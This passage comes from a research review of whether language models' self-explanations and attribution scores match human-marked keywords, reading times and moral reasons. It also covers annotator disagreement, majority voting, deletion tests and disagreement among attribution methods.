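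| Mistral, self-explanation | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Mistral, attribution | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2, self-explanation | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Llama 2, attribution | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3, self-explanation | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3, attribution | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, self-explanation | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.61 |

Attributions match the human marks better than self-explanations do in five of the nine direct comparisons. Three of those five are on FEVER, where attributions score close to chance or below it, but the self-explanations are worse than random words. A chance level of 0.34 means that people marked about a third of the text, including many small words. In one passage about where the Lincoln-Douglas debates took place, people marked "Alton", "on", "October" and "15". Mistral chose "Lincoln", "Douglas", "Illinois" and "debates", which describe the claim's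 topic but were not marked. Models also sometimes returned the wrong number of words or words that weren't in the text, whereas an attribution method always returns the required number.

The biographies gave the opposite result. Self-explanations agreed with people more closely than attributions did for all three open models, by 0.14 for Llama 3. The biographies were also the only dataset the models could classify well without further training. The models classified 83% to 90% of them correctly, but only 31% to 38% of the e-SNLI pairs, about the rate expected from guessing among three labels.

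Brandl and Eberle asked for reasons only after a correct answer, whereas Fayyaz and colleagues kept every example and asked the model to explain the *true* label, whatever it had answered. On e-SNLI, a model usually answered incorrectly, so it was usually justifying an answer it hadn't given. This is a reasonable test of whether a model can mark evidence as an annotator would, but it isn't really a self-explanation.

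The two studies look less contradictory when F1 is converted to kappa with the formula given earlier. Llama 3's self-explanations then score about 0.5 on the biographies, 0.2 on e-SNLI and slightly below zero on FEVER. Brandl and Eberle's figures cover much the same range, with film reviews highest and climate claims lowest. The conversion is rough because it uses averages over texts of different lengths. Still, in both studies agreement was high where the models did the task well and the evidence consisted of clear keywords.

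The attributions remain harder to reconcile. Relevance propagation scored near zero on film reviews, while Gradient×Input for Llama 3 scored about 0.3 on the biographies after the same conversion. The difference in method is unlikely to explain this gap, because relevance propagation was the more faithful of the two in Brandl and Eberle's deletion tests. Brandl and Eberle ranked markers and prompt text together with the words of the review. Fayyaz and colleagues probably ranked only the words of the text, since they could hardly have reached these scores if markers and prompt text had filled the top places.

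Asking for a particular number of words also made a large difference. On the biographies, Llama 2's F1 was 0.33 when it could choose how many words to name and 0.50 when the prompt asked for the number that people had marked. A self-explanation may therefore score low partly because the model highlights more or fewer words than people do.

Fayyaz and colleagues then fine-tuned the open models on the classification tasks. After that, attributions matched the words people marked better than self-explanations did in seven of the nine comparisons. For Llama 3 on e-SNLI, the F1 of Gradient×Input rose from 0.45 to 0.49, while that of the self-explanations fell from 0.43 to 0.30. On FEVER, accuracy and the F1 of Gradient×Input rose together over ten rounds of training, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.97. For self-explanations, the correlations across models and datasets ranged from −0.90 to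 0.86. The models apparently came to rely more on the words that people mark without getting any better at naming them. Training on labels alone may also have made them worse at following an instruction to list words.

The researchers also masked the selected words and counted how often the model changed its answer. Before fine-tuning, this test was useless on e-SNLI for Mistral and Llama 2, because even masking the whole text changed less than 2% of their answers. Llama 2 answered "entailment" more than 80% of the time whatever the input. After fine-tuning, masking the human-marked words changed 50% to 51% of the answers on e-SNLI. Masking the words selected by the best attribution method changed 46% to 50%, compared with 16% to 33% for words from self-explanations and 27% to 28% for random words.

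On the biographies, fine-tuning increased the overlap between Mistral's attributions and the human-marked words but reduced the model's reliance on those words. The F1 of its plain gradient rose from 0.41 to 0.47, while the share of answers that changed when the marked words were masked fell from 44% to 14%. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned additional cues and could use these when the marked words were missing.

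This comparison has no gradient scores for models that don't reveal their internals, such as GPT-4 Turbo. *Think or Step-by-Step?* (Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami, 2025) estimates word importance without gradients by swapping or removing single words in seven standard instructions and measuring how often the answers change. On 20 test prompts like "Say the word green", this method found the decisive word 90% of the time with GPT-4o mini, compared with 60% for LIME.

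The researchers also asked 15 people to choose up to three important words per instruction. For "Let's think step-by-step", GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 came closer to the human choices than Llama 2 and Mixtral did. But the text was split at spaces, so this instruction has only three words and a participant could choose all of them. With so few options, a lot of agreement would be expected by chance. Across all seven instructions, people's choices had an average overlap of 0.47 with one another, so even here the human ceiling was far below 1.

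### Reading times

Eye-tracking offers a way to measure what matters to people without asking them to choose words. As people read, their eyes stop briefly on some words and skip others. Researchers add up the time spent on each word, including any rereading, and divide it by the total for the sentence to get the word's relative fixation duration. This measures effort, which is different from evidence, since a reader may spend a long time on an unfamiliar name without considering it a reason for any conclusion.

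The models in this part had no gaze data in their training. Hollenstein and Beinborn (2021), in *Relative Importance in Sentence Processing*, compared three of them with 14 people reading an Agatha Christie novel and 30 people reading single sentences from film reviews and Wikipedia. They hid one word at a time, measured how strongly the gradient for the correct word depended on each of the others, and added up the results. For BERT, a widely used model from 2018, they got these rank correlations with reading time:

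| Ranking of words by | Novel | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| BERT, attention in the last layer | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Word length | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Shuffled scores | 0 | 0 |

Hollenstein and Beinborn concluded that gradients match human reading far better than attention weights do, and this holds for all three models. But the third row, from a separate analysis of theirs, makes the result much less impressive, because ranking words by their number of letters matches readers better than BERT does. Shuffled scores are a very weak baseline compared with word length. Long words take longer to read, and they tend to be rare content words, which usually have high gradients. BERT's gradient scores correlated with word length at 0.65 and 0.72.

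Mouratidi and Poesio (2025), in *Comparing Eye-gaze and Transformer Attention Mechanisms in Reading Tasks*, tested whether a model captures something about reading that word length doesn't. They used a regression to predict several gaze measures from word length, frequency, whether a word is a function word, and surprisal, which is how improbable a word is in its context according to a model. Adding BERT's attention or gradient scores improved the predictions on unseen data in every condition. Length therefore doesn't fully explain the agreement, although it inflates the simple correlations because it affects both gaze and model scores.

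#### What the reader is looking for

People read differently when they are searching for something, so a model that relies on the same words for the same reasons should also change which words it relies on. Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, using 48 sentences that the same people had read twice, once normally and once to find a particular relation between people, places or things. They used attention flow, which traces attention through all the model's layers, not just the last.

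| Ranking of words by | Normal reading | Reading for a relation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, attention flow | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| BERT fine-tuned on the task, attention flow | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| BERT, attention in the last layer | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| E-Z Reader | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Word rarity | 0.58 | 0.49 |

E-Z Reader is a model of eye movements that psychologists built by hand, long before language models like BERT. The readers' averages for the two ways of reading correlated at 0.72, and BERT came close to that figure on normal reading. But on a larger set of film-review sentences, E-Z Reader and word rarity alone both did better than any of the language models.

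Fine-tuning BERT on the readers' task made no difference to the match. Wu, Bolliger and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Opener Regarding Task-Based Text Gradient Saliency*, got a different result using the gradient of the correct label, so that the model had the same task as the readers and processed the whole sentence at once. On film reviews, BERT's correlation with gaze rose from 0.55 to 0.61 after fine-tuning, and most of the other models also improved. The two findings are compatible because fine-tuning changes attention patterns rather little, while the gradient of a label depends directly on how the fine-tuned model predicts that label.

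Fine-tuning increased agreement only slightly compared with the level before it. Even an untrained BERT with random weights reached 0.24 on film reviews and 0.08 on relations. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues added up the gradients of a word's pieces, which favours long words in any network, and people also take longer to read long words.

Averaging over readers also raises the scores, because individual habits and measurement noise cancel out, much as a majority vote smooths out individual highlights. The 0.61 correlation is between BERT and the average of all readers, while BERT's mean correlation with individual readers was 0.41. BERT didn't match the more accurate readers any better than the others, and RoBERTa matched the readers less well than BERT did, even though it classified more accurately.

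Gaze is also a poor substitute for marked keywords. Brandl and colleagues gave a fine-tuned BERT only the top-ranked words of a sentence, added more step by step, and recorded how quickly it became confident of the right label. Rankings from two small networks trained only for the task worked best, although their correlation with gaze was low to moderate. On film reviews, human gaze worked about as well as E-Z Reader, a model of eye movements during reading. People look at most words in a sentence because they need them to read it, but a few adjectives may be enough to classify it.

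#### Newer models

Better language models do not necessarily match reading times better. Mouratidi and Poesio compared BERT with Llama 3.1, which is about seventy times larger and can do far more. They put an instruction before each sentence similar to the one the readers had received:

| Model and method | Normal reading | Reading for a relation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, attention flow | 0.74 | 0.62 |
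| BERT, gradient | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1, gradient | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1, attention flow | −0.11 | 0.05 |

Llama 3.1's best result was about 0.40, from the raw attention weights of its second layer on normal reading. Its lower scores may be due to its left-to-right design, in which each word can influence only the words after it. This gives early words an advantage, which the researchers tried to correct for in attention flow. People often go back to earlier words with later ones in mind, and BERT processes text in both directions at once. Mouratidi and Poesio note that they can't separate the effect of reading direction from that of model size, because Llama and BERT differ in both.

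Both models' scores generally matched people's normal reading better than their reading for a relation, even when the prompt included the instruction. Knowing what to look for changed where people looked, but neither model's scores followed that change well.

Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026), in *Probing for Reading Times*, trained a regression to predict reading times from a model's internal representation of each word, one layer at a time, in English, Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish. Early layers predicted the length of the first fixation on a word, and the total time before the eyes moved on, better than surprisal did. Surprisal was better at predicting total reading time, which includes rereading, even though it is a single number per word. The best predictor varied a great deal with the language and the measure.

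This fits the earlier results, in which attention in the first layers usually matched gaze best. Early layers mostly carry information about word forms and simple structure, and the first look at a word depends heavily on both. But a successful prediction from a layer shows only that the information is there. The regression weights the layer's values to fit the gaze data, and the model itself may use those values quite differently.

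### From words to reasons

Highlighted words only roughly show a person's reasons. Two people can mark "stole" in the same sentence, one because theft harms the owner and the other because it breaks a rule. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, therefore compared people's and models' reasons directly. They selected 500 short moral cases, 100 from each of five kinds, and had three people judge each one. Seven models judged the same cases: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, which they call frontier models, and four open models with about 12 or 27 billion parameters.

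For commonsense cases, the question was whether an action is morally wrong. Anyone who said yes then chose one or more of ten principles, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping, justice, gratitude and respect. For other kinds of case, the researchers provided different lists or requested a free-text reason, which they did not score.

On the final judgements, the three frontier models matched the human majority in 88.3% to 88.9% of cases. Pairs of people agreed with each other 88.1% of the time, though matching a majority is somewhat easier than matching an individual. The reasons overlapped much less. The researchers used the Jaccard index for the principles, which is the same as intersection-over-union, and simple agreement where only one reason was allowed:

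| Reasons compared | Between people | Between frontier models | Between open models | People and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense: principles | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.566 | 0.350 |
| Excuses: principles | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.297 | 0.235 |
| Excuses: what is wrong with them | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.522 | 0.537 |
| Justice: main reason | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.573 | 0.648 |

The overlap between models and people is 0.35, compared with 0.42 between two people who judge the same case. Most of the models' shortfall from a perfect match (0.65) is therefore disagreement that exists among people anyway (0.58). For example, someone who sees a lie that hurts a friend can reasonably choose harm, truthfulness or both.

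Machidon and colleagues don't give a chance level for agreement, but harm made up 41.3% of the principles people chose and respect 18.4%. Two people who each drew one principle at random in these proportions would agree a little over 20% of the time. With 0.2 as a rough chance level and 0.42 as the ceiling, 0.35 is about two thirds of the way from chance to the ceiling. This estimate ignores that people could choose several principles.

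However, a model can score above the human figure of 0.42. Suppose two people choose harm for a case and a third chooses respect. Only one of the three pairs agrees, so the average overlap between people is 0.33. A model that chooses harm agrees with two of the three people and scores 0.67. A model that reliably picked the most common human reason would therefore beat the human figure, but these models stay below it. The frontier models agree with one another at 0.687, so their errors aren't random. Their choices differ somewhat from people's in similar ways, perhaps because their developers use similar data and training methods.

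The 0.35 pools pairs of people and models, apparently including the open models, so it doesn't describe the frontier models in particular. It also comes from 100 cases and five annotators with a similar Central European background. With so few people, a gap of 0.07 could be quite different in another group.

The cases about excuses give clearer evidence of a difference, because the models deviate in a consistent direction. In one case, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and another person replies, "No because I stole this car." Every person and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the three people called it irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on whether one must pay the toll. All the models objected to the theft and called the excuse morally wrong. Across all such cases, people chose "irrelevant" most often, at 37.9%, while the frontier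 models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time and the open models 55.8%.

Closer agreement with human judgements also did not go together with more human-like reasons. Claude and Gemini matched the human majority almost equally often, at 88.9% and 88.7%, but Gemini's choice of reasons was clearly further from the human distribution. Machidon and colleagues stress that the models stated these reasons by picking them from a fixed list, and that the reasons may not be what produced the judgements, a caution that could also apply to the reasons people gave.

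## Can human-marked keywords serve as ground truth?

An overlap score treats the human marks as correct and every difference from them as the model's error. This is fair only if the marks are accurate, which could mean three things. If a reader marks "funny" in the film review, the mark could be accurate because the word is good evidence that the review is positive, because it led the reader to label the review positive, or because it led the model to do so. Highlighting the word doesn't by itself establish any of these.

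Human-marked keywords are ground truth about which words support the label only if the reader marked all the evidence and nothing else. This is often false, since Zaidan and colleagues' classifier found plenty of useful evidence in words their annotator had left unmarked. The marks are ground truth about the reader's thinking only if people know which words influenced them. They are ground truth about the model only if it classifies reviews the way the reader does, which is usually what the researcher wants to find out. If the model relied on "fortunately", then "funny" is the wrong answer about the model, even if it is a good reason for the label.

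Salles, Vargas and Benevenuto (2025) give an example of the gap between people and models in *HateBRXplain*, a dataset of Portuguese comments with human-marked words. The explanations they computed for their hate-speech classifiers looked plausible next to the human marks, but those for the most accurate classifiers were not faithful.

### How far annotators agree

If each text had one correct set of keywords, careful annotators should mostly find it. Researchers often measure their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and it works for any number of annotators. Muscato and colleagues give figures for HateBRXplain and for an English dataset by Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, which contains about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab:

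| Dataset | Annotators per text | Alpha, labels | Alpha, marked words | IoU, marked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 3 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| HateBRXplain | 2 experts | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

An intersection-over-union of 0.35 means that two people who each mark six words in a post have about three in common. Other papers give a different alpha for HateXplain, 0.46. Mathew and colleagues report it in a passage about labels, but *Learning to Explain* lists it as agreement on marked words.

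The marks in HateXplain are hard to interpret as annotators' own reasons because of how they were collected. Three people labelled each post, and if the majority called it hateful or offensive, two or three people highlighted words that could justify that label. Mathew and colleagues tried to have the same people do both tasks, but this wasn't always possible. Some of the marks are therefore one person's reasons for a label that other people chose.

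The labels are sometimes doubtful. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that two researchers reviewed the 597 HateXplain test posts on which a new classifier disagreed with the label. They found labelling problems in 335 of them, such as posts labelled "normal" that insulted a group. Those 335 are about 17% of the 1,922 test posts, and they don't include any bad labels that the classifier agreed with. If a label is wrong, the words marked to justify it are a poor standard for judging a model that gets the label right.

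Researchers can train annotators to agree, so high agreement is not always better evidence. In *X-MuTeST* (2026), a hate-speech dataset in three languages, agreement started at 61% to 80% and rose after the researchers held extra guidance sessions and had the annotators mark the posts again. Part of the final consistency therefore comes from the guidelines. Agreement also rises if annotators start from the same suggestion. *Learning to Explain* reports an alpha of 0.84 for film-review sentences, but a language model had made the highlights and two people checked them.

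Some of the disagreement is a matter of personal habit. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), four people judged the same sentence pairs for entailment, contradiction or neither. They differed in how often they used each label, and some pairs of annotators agreed more than others, which wouldn't happen if disagreement came only from ambiguous sentences. People also don't connect labels and reasons in a fixed way. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), annotators judged statements against a text and against an image. One annotator chose "contradiction" both times but for different reasons. In another case, both explanations depended on whether the scene could be identified as Colorado, but one label was "neutral" and the other was "contradiction".

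### Who marks the words and what they are told

Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, tested whether different groups of people mark different words. They analysed answers from 744 people in six groups, split by age (younger or older) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or White). One person from each group labelled each text and marked the words that supported their label. The texts were review sentences, labelled as positive or negative, and multiple-choice common-sense questions.

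People who disagree about the label will naturally mark different words, so the researchers compared marks only where all six people had chosen the same label. This left 522 of 1,243 texts, and the marks still differed. For example, two people can both answer "bus depot" when asked where you would find people standing in a line outside, one because of "people standing" and the other because of "a line outside". On the reviews, young Black annotators agreed least with the other groups, while White annotators' marks were on average closest to everyone else's.

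The researchers then compared the marks with attributions from 16 BERT-type models. On the reviews, the attributions generally matched older annotators' marks better than younger annotators' marks. Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that a model can be equally accurate for everyone and still be "right for the right reasons" only by some groups' standards.

I would be wary of the model half of this result if it stood alone, and the numbers explain why.

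The average F1 across the 16 models was 0.29 with layer-wise relevance propagation. People marked about 30% of the words, and the researchers selected the same share of words using each model's attributions, so a random selection would score about 0.3. The average gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was only 0.054. Part of that gap could be due to chance, because a random selection would match more of the words marked by a group that marks more. The differences among people are the stronger finding because they don't depend on any attribution method.

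Jakobsen and colleagues let annotators choose their own labels because people are bad at explaining other people's choices, and because a supplied label may fit one group's intuitions better than another's. Most datasets of marked words supply the label. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* also supplied labels, and kept them and the texts the same while changing the instructions. It used 100 film-review sentences and 100 common-sense questions, all with obvious answers.

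Workers marked the fewest words when told to mark each word whose removal would make them less confident. They marked many more when the examples in the instructions showed whole phrases rather than single words. The more precise instruction improved agreement on some of the data, but the examples didn't. Some attribution methods also scored better against the marks from one instruction than those from another, although the model and its attributions were the same.

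The same experiments show that the quality of the marks depends heavily on the workers. Among workers with an approval rate above 80% on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, about 17% of submissions for the common-sense questions had no marks, even though the instructions warned that blank answers would be rejected. With a minimum approval rate of 95%, the share was about 1.7%, but some of these workers still marked only the first word or a random set of function words and punctuation. An agreement score doesn't separate such marks from genuine differences of opinion.

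### What a majority vote removes

Researchers usually merge the marks into one set by majority vote. Muscato and colleagues print a HateXplain post that attacks supporters of immigration as "idiot liberal progressives". Two annotators called it hate speech and one called it offensive:

| Marked words | Annotator 1 (hate speech) | Annotator 2 (offensive) | Annotator 3 (hate speech) | Majority | Average |
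|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| immigration, islamic, progressives, globalists | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| illegal | yes | no | yes | yes | 0.67 |
| liberal | yes | yes | no | yes | 0.67 |
| culture, refugees, idiot | no | yes | no | no | 0.33 |

The majority set is exactly what annotator 1 marked. It leaves out "idiot", the plainest insult in the post. A model that relied on "idiot" would lose points, even though one of the three annotators also marked it.

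Soft rationales, the averages in the last column, keep "idiot" with a value of 0.33. They keep mistakes too, because a careless click by one of three annotators gets the same value as a considered minority view. Here the average also mixes reasons for two different labels.

Averaging people's marks removes the information about which words each person marked together. Suppose four people read a complaint about a restaurant. Two mark "cold" and "soup", and two mark "rude" and "waiter". Each of these four words averages 0.5, so two clear reasons look like one vague reason spread over four words. A researcher needs each person's separate marks to recover the two reasons.

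### Deletion tests on human marks

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, ran the deletion tests on human marks from six datasets, using four kinds of classifier. The marks often did poorly. For RoBERTa, the most accurate classifier, removing the marked words lowered confidence by an average of 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the dataset. On five of the six datasets, keeping only the marked words preserved less confidence for RoBERTa than for simpler classifiers such as logistic regression, perhaps because better models use more of the text.

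A poor result can be the fault of the people or of the test. Carton and colleagues give two examples of each. The table converts their figures to drops in confidence, as in the formulas given earlier:

| Text | Drop with only the marked words | Drop without them | At fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997; the title is not marked in the evidence | 0.995 | 0.224 | People |
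| Comment with two insults, only one of them marked | 0 | 0.001 | People |
| "A man sits on a couch", with the claim that he is lying down | 0.998 | 0.999 | Test |
| Friendly comment with nothing marked | 0.029 | 0 | Test |

Without the title, the passage about the album says only that "it" came out in 1997. In the comment with two insults, the unmarked insult was enough for the classifier to predict an attack, so removing the marked one didn't change the prediction. In the example of the man on the couch, the words people marked were enough to show the contradiction, but the model hadn't learned that someone who is sitting isn't lying down. The friendly comment seems to pass one of the tests because the classifier predicts "no attack" even for an empty text. Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing each result with the model's output for an empty text. After this correction, the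 words marked in harmless comments were barely more informative than no text.

They also measured RoBERTa's accuracy, as distinct from its confidence, when it saw only the marked words. By this measure, the human marks were good for fact-checking (FEVER), reading comprehension (MultiRC) and Zaidan's film reviews, mixed for e-SNLI, and poor for short film-review snippets (SST) and personal attacks on Wikipedia (WikiAttack). On MultiRC, accuracy went up even though confidence went down. On e-SNLI, accuracy dropped sharply at first but improved significantly once the model had trained on texts reduced to their marked words, so much of the initial drop was due to the unfamiliar input and not to bad marks.

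The two poor results are only weak evidence against human annotators. Carton and colleagues derived the SST "marks" by a rule from people's ratings of individual phrases, so nobody highlighted anything in the snippets. On WikiAttack, people marked personal attacks, so they had nothing to mark in harmless comments. Those comments are harmless because they contain no attack, and highlighting can't show that absence.

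In another test, Carton and colleagues deleted a random part of each person's marks. On film reviews and personal attacks, the remaining marks usually still supported the label, because people had marked several words that each made the same point. On e-SNLI and MultiRC, the remaining marks soon stopped supporting the label, because the marks depended on one another. An overlap score would therefore give low recall to a model that uses two of six interchangeable words, even though the model may be relying on evidence that people would fully accept.

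### Do people know which words persuaded them?

Marked keywords may not describe the annotator's thinking. The best-known reason for doubt is Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 review, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their experiments, shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour using general ideas about what causes such behaviour, without direct access to the mental process behind it.

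By this account, people can still be right about what influenced them when the real cause is also the obvious one. Someone who marks "superb" in a glowing review is probably right. But a person who had never judged the review would mark "superb" too, so the mark isn't evidence of special insight into one's own mind. A less obvious influence, such as the length of the review or the reader's mood, may not correspond to any word that could be marked.

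Experiments on "choice blindness" show how easily people give reasons for choices they didn't make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they explained the supposed choice, sometimes by citing details that only the rejected face had. An annotator who receives a ready-made label is in a similar position, though without the deception. The annotator can mark sensible keywords without ever having made the judgement, and those marks would look the same as marks from someone who had made it.

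Ericsson and Simon argued in 1980 that verbal reports are informative if people say what they are attending to while they do a task or immediately afterwards, but much less reliable if people have to work out why they did something. Keyword marking is closest to the first case when someone searches a passage for a date, finds it and marks it, and furthest from it when someone forms an overall impression of a long review and then goes back to look for words to support it.

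Wang (2026) draws on this research in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* to argue that a plausible reason for a decision is not evidence of what caused it. Wang suggests choosing evidence to suit the claim. For a claim about which information people used, one could record their gaze or hide some of the information. For the film review, researchers could run a deletion test on people by removing "funny" for half the readers and checking whether fewer of them call the review positive. The test would have to compare separate groups, since people who have already read the word can't judge the review afresh without it.

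### Gaze instead of marks

An advantage of using gaze is that readers don't have to justify anything. In *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles*, de Langis and Kang (2023) recorded the eye movements of 20 people reading 90 short texts that were polite, impolite, positive or negative. To find the words that conveyed the style, they told readers that all the texts in a block would be, say, polite, and then surprised them with an impolite one. As a baseline, other people read the same text when they were expecting its style.

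Three other annotators had already marked the words that conveyed each text's style. In "Thank you for your kind comment", they marked "thank you", while readers' eyes rested on "your kind comment". Annotators marked adjectives more often, while readers looked more often at verbs and adverbs. Readers also spent a long time on names and usernames, which have little to do with politeness.

Gaze and marks had an intersection-over-union of 0.26 to 0.31, which de Langis and Kang interpret as partial agreement. But they counted text as important if it scored above the median, which is roughly half of the text for each measure, and two random halves would have an intersection-over-union of 0.33. The correlations between the scores were also mostly near zero, so there is little sign that the same words were important by both measures. Individual differences may explain part of this, since the readers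 and the annotators were different people.

Gaze and human-marked keywords agree better when the reader is looking for something specific. *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2024) used webcam recordings of people reading a passage to answer a question. Other people had already marked the answer in the passage. Ranking words by reading time identified the marked words with an average AUROC of about 0.6 in English and Spanish and 0.7 in German, where 0.5 is chance. Attributions from layer-wise relevance propagation reached 0.67 to 0.96 on the same task. Gaze was less accurate when the answer came late in the passage, probably because people had to read everything before it.

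Some of this weakness comes from the equipment. In a test with ten people, webcam accuracy averaged 54% for those without glasses and 20% for those with them. Unpaid volunteers, whose recordings were better, reached a median AUROC of 0.77 to 0.81 on some of the English texts. But better cameras wouldn't remove the effects of word length and difficulty. In all three languages, people who spent longer on a passage were more likely to get the answer wrong, so a long reading time can indicate confusion.

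Gaze may still be good enough for comparing attribution methods. Brandl and colleagues ranked five methods by their agreement with gaze, then by their agreement with marks. The two rankings correlated significantly in 9 of 12 combinations of model and language, with coefficients from 0.52 to 0.97. Brandl and colleagues conclude that webcam gaze can help where marks are unavailable, but can't yet replace good marks.

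### What marks are good evidence of

The best defence of human marks is that they show what people would accept as a reason, which is what matters for some purposes. For example, a moderator explaining why a post was removed needs to point to words that its writer will recognise as offensive. Human marks are a sensible guide to those words, even if they don't reflect how the annotators reached their own judgements.

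People don't all find the same explanations plausible. Muscato and colleagues asked five people to rate the plausibility of a model's highlighted words on 40 posts, on a scale of 1 to 5. One post received four 4s and a 3, while a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts received 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The joke depends on a stereotype that no single word expresses, so it is hard to say which words should be highlighted.

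Researchers can check whether people accept each other's reasons. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes this check on VariErrNLI, a dataset of about 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators gave each pair one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence reason for every label, for a total of 1,933 reasons. In a second round, they judged whether each reason, including their own, supported its label. A label is probably a legitimate reading if other annotators accept its reason, and probably a mistake if the annotator who gave it rejects that reason. The same procedure would work for marked words, and it would separate careless marks from minority views, which averaging the marks can't do.

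Human marks are most trustworthy when the evidence is known independently. If the question is when an album came out and the passage gives the date only once, an annotator who marks another sentence has made a mistake that anyone can verify. This may be why human marks did well on fact-checking and reading comprehension in Carton and colleagues' tests. Marks on film reviews and hate speech can't be checked this way, but researchers most often use these texts to compare human marks with a model's attributions.

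## Does high overlap show that a model reasons like people?

To conclude from a high overlap score that a model reasons as people do, one has to make three assumptions:

1. People marked the words that led them to their judgement.
2. The attribution method gave high scores to the words that led the model to its output.
3. If a person and a model reach the same label from the same words, they have reasoned in the same way.

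The conclusion fails if any of these assumptions is false. The assumption about the marks is doubtful because people have limited knowledge of their own reasons. Even if every annotator had perfect insight, the assumptions about attributions and shared words would still have problems.

### Why sensible highlights prove little about the model

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge an attribution method's faithfulness by whether it highlights sensible words. People want an explanation because they don't know how the model reached its output. If they could tell by looking whether the explanation was right, they would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write the correct explanations in advance and test a method against them. Human-marked keywords reflect what a model *should* rely on, and a model that gets an answer wrong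 may have relied on something else.

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject judging an explanation by whether it helps people do better at a task, although this test looks more objective. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the predictions with the better-looking highlights, so they make better decisions, even though none of the highlights show what the model relied on.

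Some uses of overlap are circular. Suppose a researcher tries five attribution methods, keeps the one that best matches the human marks, and reports that the model's attributions match human marks. Choosing the method this way raises the overlap score for any model, including one that ignores the marked words. The score is informative about the model only if the researcher has an independent reason to trust the method.

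Jacovi and Goldberg want to know how faithful an attribution method is for a given model, task or kind of input, and don't require it to be perfectly faithful. An attribution simplifies what the model does, so it will be wrong on some inputs, and they think it unproductive to keep refuting methods by counterexample. With their approach, a researcher could trust a method on film reviews but not on question answering, if someone had tested it on both.

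### Attribution methods disagree with one another

If several methods gave the same ranking of words, that would be some reason to trust them. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared five attribution methods and an attention-based measure on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on pairs of words. If there are no ties, a tau of 0 means that two methods put half of all word pairs in the same order, as random rankings would. These are some of the results for single sentences from film reviews:

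| Methods compared | Kendall's tau | Word pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.50 | 75% |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.45 | 73% |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.29 | 64% |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.06 | 53% |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 52% |

The two highest agreement values are for pairs in which one method is built on the other. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both use gradients and a blank input for comparison, but their rankings agreed barely more than random ones would. Agreement was much higher on an older kind of network, so disagreement between methods may be worse for transformers.

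These numbers probably exaggerate the disagreement that matters for overlap. Kendall's tau counts every pair of words, including pairs like "the" and "is" whose scores are both close to zero. Two methods could agree on the three most important words and still have a low tau because they order the rest differently.

Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop judging attention by its correlation with attribution methods, since those methods don't agree with each other either. They suggest trying several methods and having people check which explanations fit human intuition for the task. That may be good advice for a content moderator who needs a useful display, but it is circular as a test of whether the model itself is human-like, because the explanations would be chosen for fitting human intuition.

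*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement between attribution methods is informative only if they measure the same thing, with the same model output, comparison input and way of altering the text. Plain gradients and SHAP values measure different things, so agreement would be surprising. On this view, both can be correct, but the overlap score then depends on which quantity the researcher chose to compare with the human marks.

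Some of the disagreement comes from biases in the methods themselves. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested six methods on two BERT-based classifiers and found that the methods systematically favoured certain words and positions. If a method favours the end of a text and reviewers tend to put their verdict there, overlap will rise regardless of what the model does.

#### Tests with a known answer

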